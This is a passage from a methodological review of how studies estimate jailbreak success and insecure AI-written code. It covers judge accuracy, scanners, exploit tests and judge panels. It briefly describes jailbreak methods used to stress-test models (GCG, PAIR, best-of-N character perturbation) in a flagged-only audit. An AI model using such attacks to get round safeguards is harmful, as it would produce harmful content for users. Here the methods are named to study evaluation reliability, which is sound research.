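*A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is a much larger flagged-only audit. The researchers took 100 of HarmBench's requests and tried to get harmful responses to them from four open models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B. They used five methods:

- direct requests, with repeated sampling
- GCG, the attack that adds a computer-optimized string to the request
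- a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to improve the string
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request
- best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the characters and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful

A version of the StrongREJECT judge scored every output from 0 to 1, and people labeled only outputs that scored above 0.5. The researchers labeled 2,370 of these themselves. Hired labelers who had passed a short quiz labeled another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The labelers rated each output from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the output wouldn't work.

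The researchers describe labeling unflagged outputs as "prohibitively inefficient". Most attacks fail, and the researchers expected people to agree with the judge that the unflagged outputs were safe. Labeling them would have used up the budget and revealed few errors.

The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The counts are probably right, because the paper says that the number of outputs fell as the ratings rose from 1 to 5. In that case, StrongREJECT's precision on this set was about 22%. If the percentages are right instead, it was 78%.

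The researchers then tested four other judges, Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge, on 2,746 of the outputs. Half the outputs for each combination of attack and model were harmful. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for Gemma 27B. Changing the cutoff for a harmful verdict wouldn't have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

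Labeling errors are unlikely to explain such low scores. The researchers reviewed 90 labeling assignments and agreed on 95% of the harmful-or-safe labels. If 5% of all harmful outputs and 5% of all safe ones had the wrong label, a perfect judge would still score about 90% on the balanced subset.

The paper concludes that judges perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in adversarial evaluations, but the way the researchers chose the outputs makes low accuracy likely. StrongREJECT flagged every output in the balanced subset, so it would score exactly 50% there, however accurate it is on other outputs. The judge in the running example would also correctly label about half of a balanced sample of its own flagged outputs, but about 88% of a balanced sample of all outputs.

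Another judge's accuracy on those flags depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first judge. Suppose a second judge also has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96% on the 1,000 outputs. If its errors were unrelated to the first judge's, it would be 88% accurate on a balanced sample of the first judge's flags. If it repeated 18 of the first judge's 38 false alarms and confirmed 36 of its 40 correct flags, its accuracy on that sample would be about 71%. More overlap would bring it closer to 50%. Accuracy near 50% in the study could therefore mean that the four judges are inaccurate in general, or that they misjudge the same outputs as StrongREJECT.

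The researchers' reason for skipping unflagged outputs supports the second explanation. If people and judges would agree on nearly all of those outputs, the judges' accuracy on all outputs must be far above 50%. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 5% of outputs, and another judge is right about 55% of those and 99% of the rest. That judge is 97% accurate overall, much better than a coin flip, though it may still be a bad judge because accuracy is a weak measure when harm is rare.

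The HarmBench classifier was about 90% accurate in Gao's audit, which included both flagged and unflagged responses. Different attacks and models may explain part of the gap between that figure and the 45% to 58% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and reviewing only flagged outputs may explain the rest. Separating the two effects would require human labels for some unflagged outputs from the same attacks.

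The study gives stronger evidence that reported ASRs are inflated, because the flagged outputs determine the ASR. Best-of-N is the attack mentioned earlier whose ASR fell from the highest to the lowest after precision scaling.

But precision scaling may make best-of-N look weaker than it is. Multiplying by the precision accounts for only one flagged output per request, and an attack with many attempts may produce several. At a precision of 22%, the chance that at least one of five flagged outputs is harmful is about 70%, if the flags are independent. The scaled ASR is a fair estimate for an evaluation that stops at the first flag, but it can understate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

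Reviewing only flagged outputs also weakens the paper's finding that outputs didn't become more harmful as the attacks progressed. Suppose an attack raises the share of responses that comply from 1% to 30%. Reviewers see only the flagged responses from each stage, and these could look equally harmful throughout despite the attack becoming far more effective. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that their selection probably explains why harmfulness was already high at the start and didn't rise.

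They also released ReliableBench, which contains the 41 requests, out of 100, on which judges were most accurate. Judges averaged 70% accuracy on these, compared with 57% on all the requests. The researchers used the same labels to choose the 41 and to measure accuracy on them, so some of that improvement may be luck. The labels also cover only flagged outputs, so the set could include requests for which judges miss many harmful responses.

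### When a count of flags is a lower bound

Studies of AI-written code often have people check only what a scanner has flagged. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for "silent failures", patches that pass the available tests but are insecure. They gave 150 security tasks to seven coding-agent systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and got 1,030 valid results. Two automatic checks then screened the patches that had passed the tests: Bandit, a static analyzer for Python, and a risk score based on patterns such as user input combined with a dangerous command.

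The checks flagged 252 patches. Reviewers confirmed 170 as silent failures, including 39 that were partly fixed, and rejected the other 82 as false alarms. Nobody reviewed the patches that neither check flagged, so any missed failures would add to the 170. If the reviewers were right, at least 16.5% of the 1,030 results were silent failures. Bai and colleagues call their count conservative for the failures their checks can detect, and say it isn't an estimate of all silent failures.

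The screening could still distort their breakdown of failure types. They attribute 48.2% of the confirmed failures to omission, meaning the agent left out a necessary protection. Pattern-based checks can find a dangerous command that the agent left in place, but they may be worse at detecting a missing safeguard. Omissions could then make up a larger share of all silent failures than of the confirmed ones.

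The study also found that AI reviewers in the multi-agent systems failed to stop the confirmed failures. These cases can't show how often AI reviewers catch flaws, because if a reviewer had caught a flaw and another agent had fixed it, the final patch would have been secure and wouldn't have counted as a failure.

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) draw a less justified conclusion in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*. They used findings from CodeQL and Semgrep to show that hidden vulnerabilities in AI-written web applications are predictable from visible features, such as a login page. As mentioned earlier, an expert confirmed 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's. They write that these confirmation rates suggest their metrics are "conservative".

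High precision doesn't imply that a count is conservative. The relationship is:

flags / true vulnerabilities = sensitivity / precision

The flags undercount vulnerabilities only if the scanner's sensitivity is lower than its precision. CodeQL therefore undercounts only if it catches fewer than 82% of the real vulnerabilities. This may well be true, but a review of its findings can't show it. In the running example, the judge's sensitivity of 80% is higher than its precision of 51%, so it flags 78 outputs as harmful when only 50 are.

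False alarms can also inflate the study's main metric, the share of predictions that match at least one scanner finding, whether or not that finding is real. For applications written by Claude 4.5 Opus, 85% of predictions matched at least one CodeQL finding. If each match relied on a single finding and 18% of those findings were false alarms, about 70% of predictions would have matched a real vulnerability.

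Kordonsky and colleagues point out that their study mainly compares models, and that both scanners found consistent patterns. But a scanner that wrongly flags a common way of writing a login page will repeat the error across applications, which would also look like a consistent pattern.

### Reviewing code that no tool flagged

*SECDRIFT* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether mentioning an industry, such as banking or nuclear power, in a request affects the security of the code a model writes. Bandit and Semgrep flagged 515 of 4,152 Python programs (12.4%). A check of 50 findings confirmed 92% of them, and scaling the flagged rate by that precision would give 11.4%. The study also reviewed some unflagged code.

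Each of the study's nine tasks targeted a different weakness, and all 515 flagged programs came from three of them. To check whether the other six tasks had also produced insecure code, the two researchers randomly sampled 15 programs from each, and both labeled all 90.

| Weakness | Vulnerable programs, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 14 |
| Weak cryptography | 7 |
| Weak randomness | 2 |
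| SQL injection | 1 |
| Certificate validation | 0 |
| Hard-coded credentials | 0 |

Of the 90 programs, 24 (26.7%) were vulnerable. Nearly all the programs for one task allowed cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, but neither analyzer had flagged any of them. The numbers depend partly on judgment. The two reviewers initially disagreed on 15 programs (kappa = 0.62), mostly over cross-site scripting and weak cryptography, and settled these cases by discussion.

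The 26.7% that Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran call the analyzers' false-negative rate is a share of the unflagged items, like the 3.2% in the medical study. The analyzers flagged nothing in these six tasks, so their actual false-negative rate was 100%.

The paper's counts allow a rough estimate of the overall vulnerability rate, which the paper doesn't give. With about 461 programs per task, the six tasks without flags produced about 2,770 programs. If 26.7% of those were vulnerable, the analyzers missed about 740. If the 92% precision holds for all flagged programs, about 470 of them were truly vulnerable. That makes about 1,210 vulnerable programs out of 4,152, or 29%, more than twice the reported 12.4%.

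With 90 programs reviewed, sampling error alone gives the estimate a range of roughly 25% to 33%. The researchers didn't review the roughly 870 unflagged programs from the other three tasks, so the estimate also leaves out any vulnerable programs among them. By this calculation, the analyzers caught at most about 39% of the vulnerable programs.

The review does little to change the paper's main conclusion that mentioning an industry in the prompt has no clear effect. The analyzers flagged 14.0% of programs written from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written from industry prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. In the reviewed sample, the analyzers missed vulnerabilities in 8 of 29 programs from neutral prompts and 6 of 32 from industry prompts, a difference also too small to show an effect.

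The misses matter more for the paper's advice to choose a model with a low vulnerability rate. Among the five models that wrote code for every prompt, the flagged rates ranged from 11.6% to 16.1%, a gap of 4.5 percentage points. The missed vulnerabilities would add about 18 points to the average rate. If some models produce cross-site scripting vulnerabilities more often than others, counting the missed ones could change the ranking. The review covered only 15 programs per weakness across six models, which is too few to show whether it would.

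### Reviewing only disputed outputs

Evaluators sometimes add a second judge and have people review only the outputs on which the two judges disagree. Medical laboratories call a similar procedure discrepant analysis. Lipman and Astles (1998) describe it in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*. A laboratory runs a new test and a comparison test on every specimen, then uses a third test to settle any disagreements. When the first two agree, the laboratory accepts their shared result.

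In *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (1996) argued that discrepant analysis makes the new test's sensitivity and specificity look too high, even if the third test used to resolve disagreements is perfect. W. Miller also criticized the method in a 1998 paper subtitled "When Two Wrongs Do Not Make a Right".

The two judges discussed above show how the bias arises. Each has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96% on the 1,000 outputs, and they share some errors.

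| | Both flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 36 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Safe | 18 | 20 | 20 | 892 |

The judges disagree on 48 outputs. If people review these and label every one correctly, they find eight harmful outputs. Adding the 54 outputs that both judges flagged brings the number labeled harmful to 62, so the reported rate is 6.2%, although the true rate is 5%.

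The first judge flagged 58 of those 62 outputs, so its sensitivity appears to be 94% instead of 80%. Its specificity appears to be 98% instead of 96%. Reviewers never see 24 of its 48 errors (six misses and 18 false alarms) because the second judge made the same mistakes.

The bias grows as the judges become more alike. Two copies of the same judge would never disagree, so people would review none of the outputs and both copies would appear to make no errors.

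The same bias can arise when one of the two labels comes from a person, as in the second round of labeling for *AI Security Leaderboard*. Relabeling only the outputs on which the person and the judge disagreed can correct human mistakes that made the judge look wrong, but it can't reveal outputs that both mislabeled the same way. If the leaderboard's 23.6% miss rate uses the revised labels, it is more likely to be too low than too high.

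Medical researchers still use discrepant analysis. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes further testing of 62 disputed results. Afterward, the new test's agreement with positive reference results rose to 95.3%, even though 34 disputes remained unresolved. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers also investigated disputed results but kept the original performance figures. People evaluating AI judges could likewise calculate a judge's error rates from the first round of labels and report the second round separately.

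To find the errors that two judges share, people must review outputs on which the judges agree. In the example, a third of the 54 outputs that both judges flagged are false alarms, so reviewers would soon notice the problem in a small random sample of them. The six shared misses are much harder to find because they are among the 898 outputs that neither judge flagged.

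## Studies of vulnerable code: analyzers, LLM auditors, manual review and exploit tests

An evaluator can sometimes prove that code is insecure by attacking it. If a crafted password makes a login page reveal its user database, the evaluator can label the code vulnerable based on what the program did, not only on a reader's opinion. Evaluators can rarely test harmful text this way. But writing a working attack takes much more effort than scanning code, so many studies still rely on static analyzers, language models or human reviewers.

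Most of these studies sort flaws by CWE category. CWE-89, SQL injection, covers programs that build a database command from a user's input without neutralizing special characters, so the input can run as part of the command. CWE-22, path traversal, covers programs that let a user-supplied file name lead outside the permitted folder. MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, also publishes a list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, and many benchmarks draw their tasks from it.

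Benchmarks often build each task around a single CWE, so a reviewer only has to decide whether the code contains that weakness. Even this question may have no answer if the reviewer sees only one function. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) gives the example of a function that uses a pointer without checking that it points to valid memory. The function is safe if every caller has already checked, so two careful reviewers could label it differently because they imagine different callers.

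### CodeQL and Semgrep on 1,080 samples

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, from February 2026, compared two analyzers with human labels. GPT-4o wrote 1,080 Python samples, ten for each of 108 tasks, by criticizing and then improving its own code. One reviewer labeled every sample for the target CWE, and a second reviewer labeled one sample per task. They discussed disagreements, and a faculty member resolved any that remained.

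The reviewers' kappa was 0.94, which implies about three disagreements among the 108 samples. The paper gives this figure after describing their discussions, so they may have settled some disagreements before calculating it. The other 972 labels are based on one person's reading.

The reviewers labeled 39% of the samples, about 421, as vulnerable. The paper gives precision and sensitivity for each analyzer and for the flags they shared. The approximate counts below are calculated from those figures.

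| | Caught (of 421) | Missed | False alarms (of 659) | Precision | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | | | | 39% |
| CodeQL | 143 | 278 | 71 | 67% | 20% |
| Semgrep | 227 | 194 | 210 | 52% | 40% |
| Either tool flags | 244 | 177 | 241 | 50% | 45% |
| Both tools flag | 126 | 295 | 40 | 76% | 15% |

Semgrep's reported vulnerability rate was almost exactly right only because its 194 misses nearly offset its 210 false alarms. CodeQL's flags were correct more often, but it missed two-thirds of the vulnerable samples and reported half the true rate.

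The paper also states that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's matched the human labels, but its precision and sensitivity figures imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, which would put CodeQL ahead. Either way, both analyzers did little better than calling every sample secure, which would have matched 61% of the labels.

One of the missed flaws was in a program that redirects visitors only to addresses matching a pattern for a permitted website. An attacker could write an address that matches the pattern but leads to a different site. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure, and neither analyzer flagged it. GPT-4o found the problem once the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects.

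Both analyzers often reported weaknesses other than the target CWE, but the human reviewers didn't check those findings. Some samples they labeled secure may therefore contain a different flaw, and the true share of vulnerable code could be above 39%.

### Any flag or both flags

The reported rate of vulnerable code rises from 15% when both analyzers must flag a sample to 45% when either one is enough. Gong and colleagues used the looser rule in a study that the paper reviews, marking a sample as vulnerable if CodeQL, Bandit or a human reviewer flagged it.

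Requiring both analyzers to flag the code removes false alarms but adds misses, and accepting a flag from either does the opposite. Neither rule was much better than a single analyzer at telling vulnerable code from secure code. Youden's J, the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, is between 0.21 and 0.24 for each analyzer alone and for both rules.

Combining the two tools helps so little because they mostly find the same flaws. Semgrep caught 126 of the 143 vulnerable samples that CodeQL caught, so adding CodeQL to Semgrep under the either-flag rule finds only 17 more and adds 31 false alarms. No rule for combining flags can recover a flaw that neither tool detects, such as the cross-site scripting in *SECDRIFT*.

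### Language models as auditors

A language model can also search for flaws itself. Liu and Böhme's auditor, CREED, infers what a function's developer assumed, then looks for conditions where the assumption fails. In one case, a login function returned the same error for an unknown user as for a wrong password, to hide which accounts exist. But it did extra work only for real users, so an attacker could identify them from the response time.

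CREED found and explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities. A finding counted only if its explanation fit the published evidence about the flaw, so flagging the right function for the wrong reason did not count. CREED produced 7.9 findings for each known vulnerability it matched. Many of the unmatched findings looked reasonable to Liu and Böhme, so treating them all as false alarms would overstate CREED's errors.

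False alarms are a bigger problem when tools scan whole projects. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared specialized LLM detectors, general coding agents and traditional analyzers. The coding agents found the largest share of 265 known vulnerabilities. But on 24 active open-source projects, 5,896 of 6,442 sampled warnings (92%) were false alarms. That figure combines very different tools, and the lowest overall share of false alarms for any tool was 9% in C and C++ and 32% in Java.

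OpenAI's Codex produced most of those labels, and people checked samples of its work. Codex was also one of the coding agents in the comparison, so it may have favored any of its own warnings that it labeled.

### Using a language model to filter alerts

Analyzers miss flaws and language models raise too many alarms, so some researchers connect them in a cascade. The analyzer or scanner raises alerts, and a language model then decides which ones to keep. This changes both error rates:

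cascade sensitivity = scanner's sensitivity × share of its correct alerts kept

cascade false-alarm rate = scanner's false-alarm rate × share of its false alarms kept

Neither share can exceed 1, so filtering can remove false alarms but can't add a flaw that the scanner missed.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* using Burp Suite, a scanner that sends crafted requests to a running web application and examines the responses. They prepared 200 cases, 87 of them with real flaws, on two deliberately insecure training sites. For each Burp detection, their system resent the request and had a language model, GLM-4, judge the response.

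| | Flaws caught (of 87) | False alarms (of 113) | Precision | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | | | | 43.5% |
| GLM-4 alone | 87 | 96 | 48% | 91.5% |
| Burp alone | 70 | 21 | 77% | 45.5% |
| Burp, then GLM-4 | 54 | 11 | 83% | 32.5% |

The filter removed 10 false alarms but also discarded 16 real flaws. Precision improved, but the reported rate moved further from the true rate, and Youden's J fell from 0.62 to 0.52. A review of the remaining alerts would reveal only the improvement in precision.

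Burp did not flag 17 of the 33 flaws missing from the final list, so the cascade never passed them to GLM-4. GLM-4 could have caught them, since it flagged all 87 flaws when run alone.

Nearly all the reports the filter removed were for SQL injection. It removed 10 of the 12 false alarms in that category but kept only 5 of the 18 real flaws. A database error in the response can come from a successful attack or from harmless input that happens to contain database code, and the two look much alike. The filter kept every report of command injection and file inclusion, including the false alarms.

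The way a scanner groups its detections also affects how well models can filter out false alarms. Burp combined its 91 detections into about 30 alerts, and about five of these contained all 21 false alarms, mixed with real flaws. When the models gave one verdict per alert, they removed at most nine false alarms, and doing so left only 45 of the 87 flaws. Judging each detection separately allows a model to remove a false alarm without also discarding the real flaws in the same alert.

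There were only 21 false alarms to remove, so the estimated share that the filter removes is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 19% to 76%.

A stricter filter can keep many more of the real flaws. *VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) requires the language model to support its verdict with facts about the program, such as which object a function receives. A separate program analysis then checks those facts. This guards against the problem Liu and Gao found, that models repeat claims about code without verifying them.

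On 187 labeled analyzer reports, VulnSAGE rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. Without its checks, it accepted 14 false alarms instead of 4 in one set of 48 reports.

But an analyzer had already reported these 90 real defects, so keeping 94% of them isn't the same as finding 94% of all defects. If an equally accurate filter had checked CodeQL's flags in the 1,080-sample study, it would have kept about 135 of the 143 correct flags and 6 of the 71 false alarms. Precision would have risen from 67% to 96%, but the reported vulnerability rate would have fallen to 13%, a third of the true 39%.

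Chen, Zhou and colleagues also applied VulnSAGE to 45,440 alerts from five analyzers on 200 popular C and C++ projects. It kept 1,040 alerts, which pointed to 486 separate candidate defects. Their test environment could run 154 of these, and VulnSAGE reproduced 104 by triggering the faulty behavior. The reproductions are strong evidence for those 104 defects, but they can't show how many real defects were among the 44,400 alerts that VulnSAGE filtered out.

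### Labeling code by running it

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), the first large benchmark from Meta, used a static analyzer called the Insecure Code Detector both to choose coding tasks and to label the results. The paper reported that the detector had a precision of 96% and a sensitivity of 79%, based on 50 hand-labeled outputs per programming language. The tasks came from open-source code that the detector had flagged, so they favored weaknesses it had rules for, and its sensitivity on other code may well be lower.

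Newer benchmarks that have taken the place of Meta's detector, such as CWEval and BaxBench, run the code instead. *MACGen* (2026) still uses the detector alongside both.

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *CWEval* that analyzers fail because they check how code is written instead of what it does. They show a CodeQL rule that catches two insecure URL checks, misses two slightly different ones, and flags a secure one. They also found that Meta's detector, when rerun on the 1,916 vulnerable samples in its own benchmark, flagged only 562 of them again, because many were incomplete snippets.

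CWEval has 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in five languages. Each task has functional tests, which check that the code does its job with ordinary input, and security tests, which supply hostile input and check for a bad outcome, such as an invalid memory access or a program that never finishes. Each task also includes a secure solution that passes both sets of tests and an insecure one that passes only the functional tests, which shows that the security tests can detect the weakness.

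The functional tests are necessary because a program that does nothing would pass every security test. Peng and colleagues used them to examine a version of CodeLlama that other researchers had trained to write safer code. On separate benchmarks for security and functionality, the training had seemed to improve security without reducing functionality. On CWEval, the share of outputs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that both worked and passed the security tests fell from 13.8% to 7.4%.

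*BaxBench* (2025) applies the same idea to complete web applications. Models build 28 kinds of application in 14 programming frameworks. Security experts wrote exploits that attack each application through its public interface, so the same exploit works regardless of the language the model used.

Agents score much lower on the most recent of these benchmarks, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks. In each task, an agent writes the affected function, the whole file or a large part of the project from instructions that never mention security. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that passed both the functional and security tests on 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the functional tests on 89.1% of tasks and both sets on 24.7%, so its code worked but was vulnerable on 64.4%.

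These percentages don't estimate how much AI-written code overall is vulnerable, because every task is built around a known flaw and the selection favored difficult tasks. They also depend on the instructions. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%.

Tests can contain mistakes too. Many of the security tests that Wu and colleagues took from an earlier dataset inspected the source text instead of running an attack, so a solution could sometimes pass by including the right comment. Five security experts rewrote these tests. To check the new versions, the researchers pasted the lines of the correct fix into vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the code failed.

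### When the attack fails

A successful exploit is strong evidence of a flaw, but a failed one shows only that the particular attack didn't work. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes exploit tests as giving an upper bound on security, since no test suite can try every malicious input. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), which uses CWEval, similarly calls code that passes its functionality tests "functionally plausible" rather than correct.

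Exploit tests have almost no false alarms, so the rate they report is close to sensitivity times the true rate (Se × π), as is a flagged rate multiplied by precision. If the exploits miss many vulnerabilities, the reported rate falls far below the true rate.

von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, show how large that gap can be. They had language models write new exploits for BaxBench's 28 applications, then ran the old and new exploits on the same 2,227 working solutions. The new exploits broke more than twice as many. If nearly all of those successes were genuine, the experts' exploits had caught fewer than half of the insecure solutions.

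The new exploits had gaps too, missing 164 solutions that the old ones had broken, mostly because they didn't check for passwords stored as plain text. Changing the exploits also changed individual scores. When reminded to write secure code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced working applications that resisted every exploit 70% of the time under the old set and 54% under the new one.

Von Arx and colleagues write that exploit tests have no false positives, but their own audit found that one of the 71 new exploits was unsound. Attacks meant to exhaust an application's memory or processing power also often gave misleading results in both sets, so they excluded that category. Some of the remaining increase may also come from a broader definition of insecure code, since improper input validation was one of the two most common findings.

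Ordinary tests can miss a flaw even when it occurs on every run. VulnSAGE found that a version of the file compressor 7-Zip read from memory it had already released. The tests passed because that memory still held the old value, so the program gave the right answer. The error appeared only when the researchers built the program with a tool that detects invalid memory access.

Sometimes the tests don't finish, which leaves an output without a security label. *BaxBench* results in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) show how much this can matter. In one run, with a model given no security instructions, the tests finished for 23 of 28 applications, and exploits broke 9 of those 23 (39%). In another, with an agent given a list of security requirements, the tests finished for only 18 applications, and exploits broke 3 of those 18 (17%).

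Depending on how the unfinished cases turn out, the share of breakable applications could be from 32% to 50% in the first run and from 11% to 46% in the second. These ranges overlap, so the figures alone can't establish that the second set of applications was safer. The runs also used different frameworks.

Running an attack doesn't settle what the program should have refused to do, either. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, agents almost never prevented information exposure, passing both sets of tests in 0.7% of attempts. The instructions didn't say which data to withhold, so the label depends on a policy the benchmark's designers had in mind. Real projects have similar disputes. Maintainers responded to 26 of the defects that VulnSAGE had reproduced, confirming 24 and rejecting two as intended behavior.

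## Panels, votes and debates among judges

Combining CodeQL and Semgrep barely helped because the two tools mostly found the same flaws. Evaluators of harmful text have the same problem when they combine judges into a panel and settle disagreements by vote.

The argument for a panel is simple arithmetic. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

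0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Five such judges would reach 94.2%, and nine would reach 98.0%. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. As the number of independent voters grows, the accuracy of their majority approaches 100%, provided each voter is right more than half the time.

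Judges on a panel probably don't make independent errors, because language models learn from overlapping text and go through similar training. An output that misleads one judge may well mislead the others.

### The effective number of judges

A formula from survey statistics shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

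The error correlation r is 0 if one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 if all the judges err on exactly the same outputs. Averaging the verdicts of n judges divides the variance by n if their errors are independent, but only by the effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), if their errors are correlated. Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.5 therefore provide as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

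Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, which depends on how the errors overlap. Suppose the three judges above all give the same verdict on a random half of the outputs and err independently on the rest. Their error correlation is then 0.5, and the majority is right 84.8% of the time, so the panel keeps half of its advantage over a single judge.

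### Any flag, majority or unanimity

A panel can label an output harmful if any judge flags it, if most do, or only if all do. The table gives average counts under each rule for the running example, in which 50 of 1,000 outputs are harmful. Each of the three judges has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%. In the columns for shared errors, the judges give identical verdicts on a random half of the outputs, as before.

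| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Reported rate | Misses, shared errors | False alarms, shared errors | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10 | 38 | 7.8% | 10 | 38 | 7.8% |
| Any flag | 0.4 | 110 | 15.9% | 5 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Majority | 5 | 4 | 4.9% | 8 | 21 | 6.4% |
| Unanimous | 24 | 0.1 | 2.6% | 17 | 19 | 5.2% |

With independent errors, the majority rule reduces both misses and false alarms. The any-flag rule nearly eliminates misses but triples the false alarms, and the unanimous rule does the reverse. Shared errors bring every rule's results closer to those of a single judge. They most weaken the unanimous rule's main advantage, its low number of false alarms, because all three judges now flag 19 safe outputs. The unanimous rule's reported rate of 5.2% is close to the true rate only because its 17 misses nearly offset those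 19 false alarms.

"Unanimous" can also mean the opposite rule, depending on which verdict needs everyone's support. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had committees of language models review AI-written database queries and accept a query only if every member called it correct. This is the any-flag rule, since one objection was enough to reject a query. They chose it because a wrong query can silently corrupt an analysis, while a good query that the committee rejects only goes to a person.

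Ullah and Serwadda formed every possible committee from six open models and tested them on 492 queries. For reference labels, they ran each query on ten databases and compared its results with those of a human-written query. Small committees of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries while passing many correct ones, but performance depended heavily on which models were on the committee.

### Estimating accuracy without reference labels

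A vote counts every judge equally, even if some are much better than others. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each judge's error rates from the verdicts alone. It typically starts with the majority vote as each output's provisional label. It then measures each judge's sensitivity and specificity against those labels and uses them to recalculate the probability that each output is harmful. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

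The recalculation multiplies the odds of harm by a factor for each judge:

odds of harm = π / (1 − π) × (one factor per judge)

A judge's flag multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by Se / (1 − Sp), and the absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − Se) / Sp. For the judges in the running example, these factors are 20 and about 0.21. An output flagged by two of the three judges has an 81% chance of being harmful, and one flagged by all three has a 99.8% chance.

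Multiplying the factors is valid only if the judges' errors are independent given the true label. With the shared errors in the table, only 63% of the outputs that all three judges flag are harmful.

Shared errors also distort estimates of the judges' accuracy. Suppose a panel contains two copies of a judge that is right 80% of the time and a separate judge that is right 90% of the time. Half the outputs are harmful, and each judge is equally accurate on harmful and safe ones. The copies always agree, and the better judge agrees with them 74% of the time. Without reference labels, the simplest explanation is that the copies are perfect and the third judge is only 74% accurate. The Dawid-Skene method would then use the copies' label for every output, and the best judge's labels would have no effect.

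*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested Dawid-Skene on real verdicts. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. A majority vote of the models was right on 72.0% of items, and Dawid-Skene on 70.7%. On three other datasets, Dawid-Skene ranged from 0.1 points worse than the majority vote to 0.8 points better. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on reference labels, which Dawid-Skene doesn't use, never added more than 0.2 points.

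### Panels and debates that helped

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, when evaluators often relied on a single large model such as GPT-4. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, favored related models less, and cost less than a seventh as much. The datasets tested the general quality of answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety labels. Kohli points out that a panel can do better than a typical judge and still do worse than its own best member.

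In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a debate instead of a vote. A critic argues that a response is harmful, a defender challenges that argument, and a third agent reads the exchange and gives a score from 1 to 10. Before the debate, the system removes obvious refusals and chooses five aspects of safety for both sides to address. To test it, Lin and colleagues built HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 human-labeled responses from 11 models.

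The table shows how well the system matched the human labels when it ran on Qwen3-14B, a small open model.

| Judge | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 round | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 rounds | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 rounds | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| 4 rounds | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 rounds | 0.722 | $4.66 |
| GPT-4o, no debate | 0.759 | $9.03 |

Debate clearly improved the small model, and the first round provided about three-quarters of the gain. The differences between three, four and five rounds are too small to mean much. But one call to GPT-4o matched human judgments better than any length of debate, so the result mainly supports debate as a way to save money. The debaters were all copies of Qwen, so their improvement came from examining each response more thoroughly, and no other model could correct a mistake that Qwen would always make.

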